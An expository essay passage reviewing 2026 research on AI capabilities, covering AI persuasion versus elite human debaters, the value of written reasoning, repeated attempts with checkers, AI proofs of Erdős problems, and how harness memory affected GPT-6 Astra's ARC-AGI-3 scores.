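A model can also beat experts with ordinary facts if it delivers them quickly enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy issues in typed conversations. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

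The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's minds more. Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours of practice with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' typing speed and message length.

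| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points for the difference. The unrestricted AI's lead over the coached debaters therefore came from its speed, the length of its messages, or both. The experiment limited both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

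Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends mainly on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited AI. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they changed people's minds, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments, also led by Hackenburg, in which factual detail mattered more than personalised messages or larger models.

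The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made roughly 4.6 afterwards. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average.

The rules of the experiment also slowed people down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of ready-made arguments might have come closer to matching the unrestricted AI.

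These results support the computation account. Humans could understand the AI's arguments, since the arguments only worked if members of the public could follow them. The AI got its facts from reading, but the limited AI presumably knew as much as the unrestricted one, and it only matched the debaters.

In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This experiment didn't include a limited AI, so it doesn't show whether speed was again the reason the AI did better.

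Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### What written reasoning adds

A model that answers immediately has to finish its calculation in a single forward pass. If it writes out its steps, it gets more passes and can use the earlier steps as input. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two.

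*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) tests the effect of written reasoning by comparing two chemistry models, one trained on worked solutions and the other on the same data with the reasoning removed. The reasoning model did better on most tasks, but reasoning made little difference on some, such as completing a partial text code for a molecule.

Training on relevant examples can matter more than reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which research ideas would succeed. On an independent test set, Qwen3 scored 63.4% when trained to answer directly and between 56.5% and 67.5% when trained to reason first, depending on the training method. Without this training, it scored 2.7% when it answered directly and 20.1% when it reasoned. If each question offered two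 ideas, guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reasoning in some of the strongest current models. They collected 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs, ran the experiments, and asked five models to predict how much each change would help or hurt. They analysed the 269 proposals with both a result and usable predictions.

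The table gives r², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. Bansal and colleagues say that r² varied little with reasoning for the last two models.

| Model | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | | 0.13 |

More reasoning helped the three strongest models, but even at their lowest reasoning setting they did better than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at their highest. What a model had learned in training therefore mattered more in this test than how long it reasoned. The lowest setting still allows some reasoning, so the test doesn't show how the models would do without any. Bansal and colleagues didn't test human researchers, so the results can't show whether reasoning helps models beat them.

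The BrainBench study left open whether step-by-step reasoning would help models predict neuroscience results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues suspected it wouldn't, because such predictions depend on many noisy signals rather than a chain of deductions. However, reasoning moderately improved the best models' predictions of machine learning experiments, which are also noisy. The same may not hold for neuroscience, but their suspicion now needs testing on current models.

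### Many attempts and a checker

A model can also use more answer-time compute by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 0.87 probability of solving it at least once in k = 100 independent attempts.

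Repeated attempts help only on problems the model has some chance of solving. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model has a 4% chance of solving the first on each attempt and no chance of solving the second. Its average success rate per attempt is 2%. With 100 attempts, it would solve the first problem 98% of the time and the second never, for an average of 49%. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^100 to the 2% average would instead give 87%.

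Even a few attempts can increase the number of problems a model solves. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, covers a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved six of them in each of two runs and eight different ones in total. The set is no longer a good test of the strongest models, since OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

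Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise the right answer. If each of 100 attempts has a 2% chance of being correct, about 98 answers will be wrong, and choosing the most common answer won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. A checker that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones will accept about two correct answers and one wrong one, so about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

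Repeated attempts are therefore most useful in areas where answers are easy to check reliably, such as formal mathematics. On BrainBench, the only real check would be to run the neuroscience experiment, so someone with 100 generated predictions would still have to decide which one to believe.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers also use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives language models new abilities or just makes them more likely to use the ones they have.

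Researchers can test whether training added an ability or made an existing one more reliable by comparing the model before and after training with different numbers of attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 50%. With one attempt, the trained model is 25 times as likely to succeed. With 100 attempts, the original model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once and the trained model almost always does, so most of the difference disappears. If the original model still failed after a very large number of attempts, it would be more reasonable to conclude that training had added an ability.

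There isn't a sharp line between these cases. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a correct proof it has almost no chance of writing. If that chance is one in a million, 100 attempts have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the proof, so in practice the model can't solve the problem.

A short period of training may mostly make existing abilities easier to use, while a long one can build new ones. When Miłosz and colleagues gave a strong chess network extra training, it recovered only solutions it already had some chance of choosing. But AlphaZero started with random moves, so it must have gained almost all its skill through reinforcement learning.

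### Open problems with a fixed budget

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI models on 68 of his conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought were the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the model can make many attempts with little risk that a wrong proof will pass.

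Lean also makes the task harder. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another of Erdős's problems grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the solution relied on. A model might find a correct proof but run out of money before writing it in Lean.

Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

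Astra had a larger budget than planned. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost no more than $300 at Astra's real prices. This ruled out a third solution, which had cost $405.

A score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than Sol. If each solution had been equally likely to come from either model, Astra would have produced both one time in four. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model, and the table includes all its solutions.

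| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. Sol solved neither. A model as good as Astra at these problems would probably have solved at least one, so Sol's failure is unlikely to be bad luck. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so $300 bought it about twice as many, and a smaller token budget doesn't explain its failure either. But Astra's higher price could mean that it is a larger network, which would do more calculation for each token.

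Longer answers and repeated attempts account for the increase from two solutions to five, although the software changes may also have helped. The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so a larger budget for each attempt seems to have been necessary. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

More attempts didn't help with most of the problems. Astra made a total of 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one success, so Astra's average chance per attempt on these problems, at these budgets, was probably below 2%.

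AI can still solve some of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks progress on the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. Outsiders don't know how much computation OpenAI used for each proof, so they can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from longer attempts.

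Bloom selected problems that people had failed to solve, so the human score is zero by design. The test shows that AI can solve some problems that mathematicians haven't, but it can't show which is better at research mathematics in general.

### Can mathematicians follow the solutions?

Problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. In a set of n powers of two like this one, the largest number is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was only about 22% of 2^n, and Erdős conjectured that it couldn't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n if the set is large enough.

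Astra's proof uses matrices, a standard tool of linear algebra. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. An expert could therefore follow the idea and connect it with familiar mathematics. The disproof of problem 74 doesn't need advanced theory.

These solutions are poor evidence for ideas that people can't understand, though they might contain ideas that are new to mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts haven't yet fully digested the proofs, and that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. In that case, Astra's advantage would be that it could try many combinations of known methods.

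After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The model therefore didn't simply reproduce one stored solution to either problem. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

### Remembering earlier work

The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a system's score can rise sharply without more training or computation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar computer games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives Astra's scores with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games.

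With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. Both harnesses use the same network. The table gives the scores and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
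|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every reasoning level. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard runs, so more computation can't explain their better scores. With the Standard harness, Astra probably had to work out many of the same things again, as a chess program would if it discarded its search after every move.

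The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. This shows how important the harness is, but not that Astra could win without much computation. The setting controls how much the model reasons before each reply, and a game can take many replies. With each harness, the runs set to "none" cost the most.

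Oddly, no reasoning did better than low reasoning with the Standard harness. Low reasoning cost less in total, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model does the same amount of work with and without reasoning.

The harness also matters when comparing Astra with Sol. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it is fairer to compare it with Astra's 62.7% than with the 99.9% that many reports use. The improvement is still very large. Sol also did better with more memory. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its results.

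None of this shows that Astra outperforms experts at these games, because ARC Prize took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra's visible notes contain some evidence about how it represents the games. It invented a compact shorthand for things like the positions of objects and the order in which to move them. ARC Prize was able to explain examples of this shorthand in ordinary words, so the notes look unusual but describe familiar things. They don't show what is in the hidden reasoning or the network's activations.

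### Undisclosed training compute

Both tests suggest that Astra's network is better than Sol's, but they don't show why. Astra might have had more training compute, better text, more reinforcement learning or a better design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment together.

The developers of these models don't publish how much computation they use for training, so researchers can't measure how much extra training would replace a longer answer, as Jones did for search in Hex. They also can't separate the effect of reading more text from the effect of training a larger network on it.

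The work with small neuroscience models is closer to a proper experiment, because the researchers knew exactly what text the models were trained on and how large they were. To do the same for mathematics, researchers would have to train several models on the same text with different amounts of compute, then test each one on the same open problems with the same compute budgets. Only a few companies could afford this at the scale of Astra or Sol.
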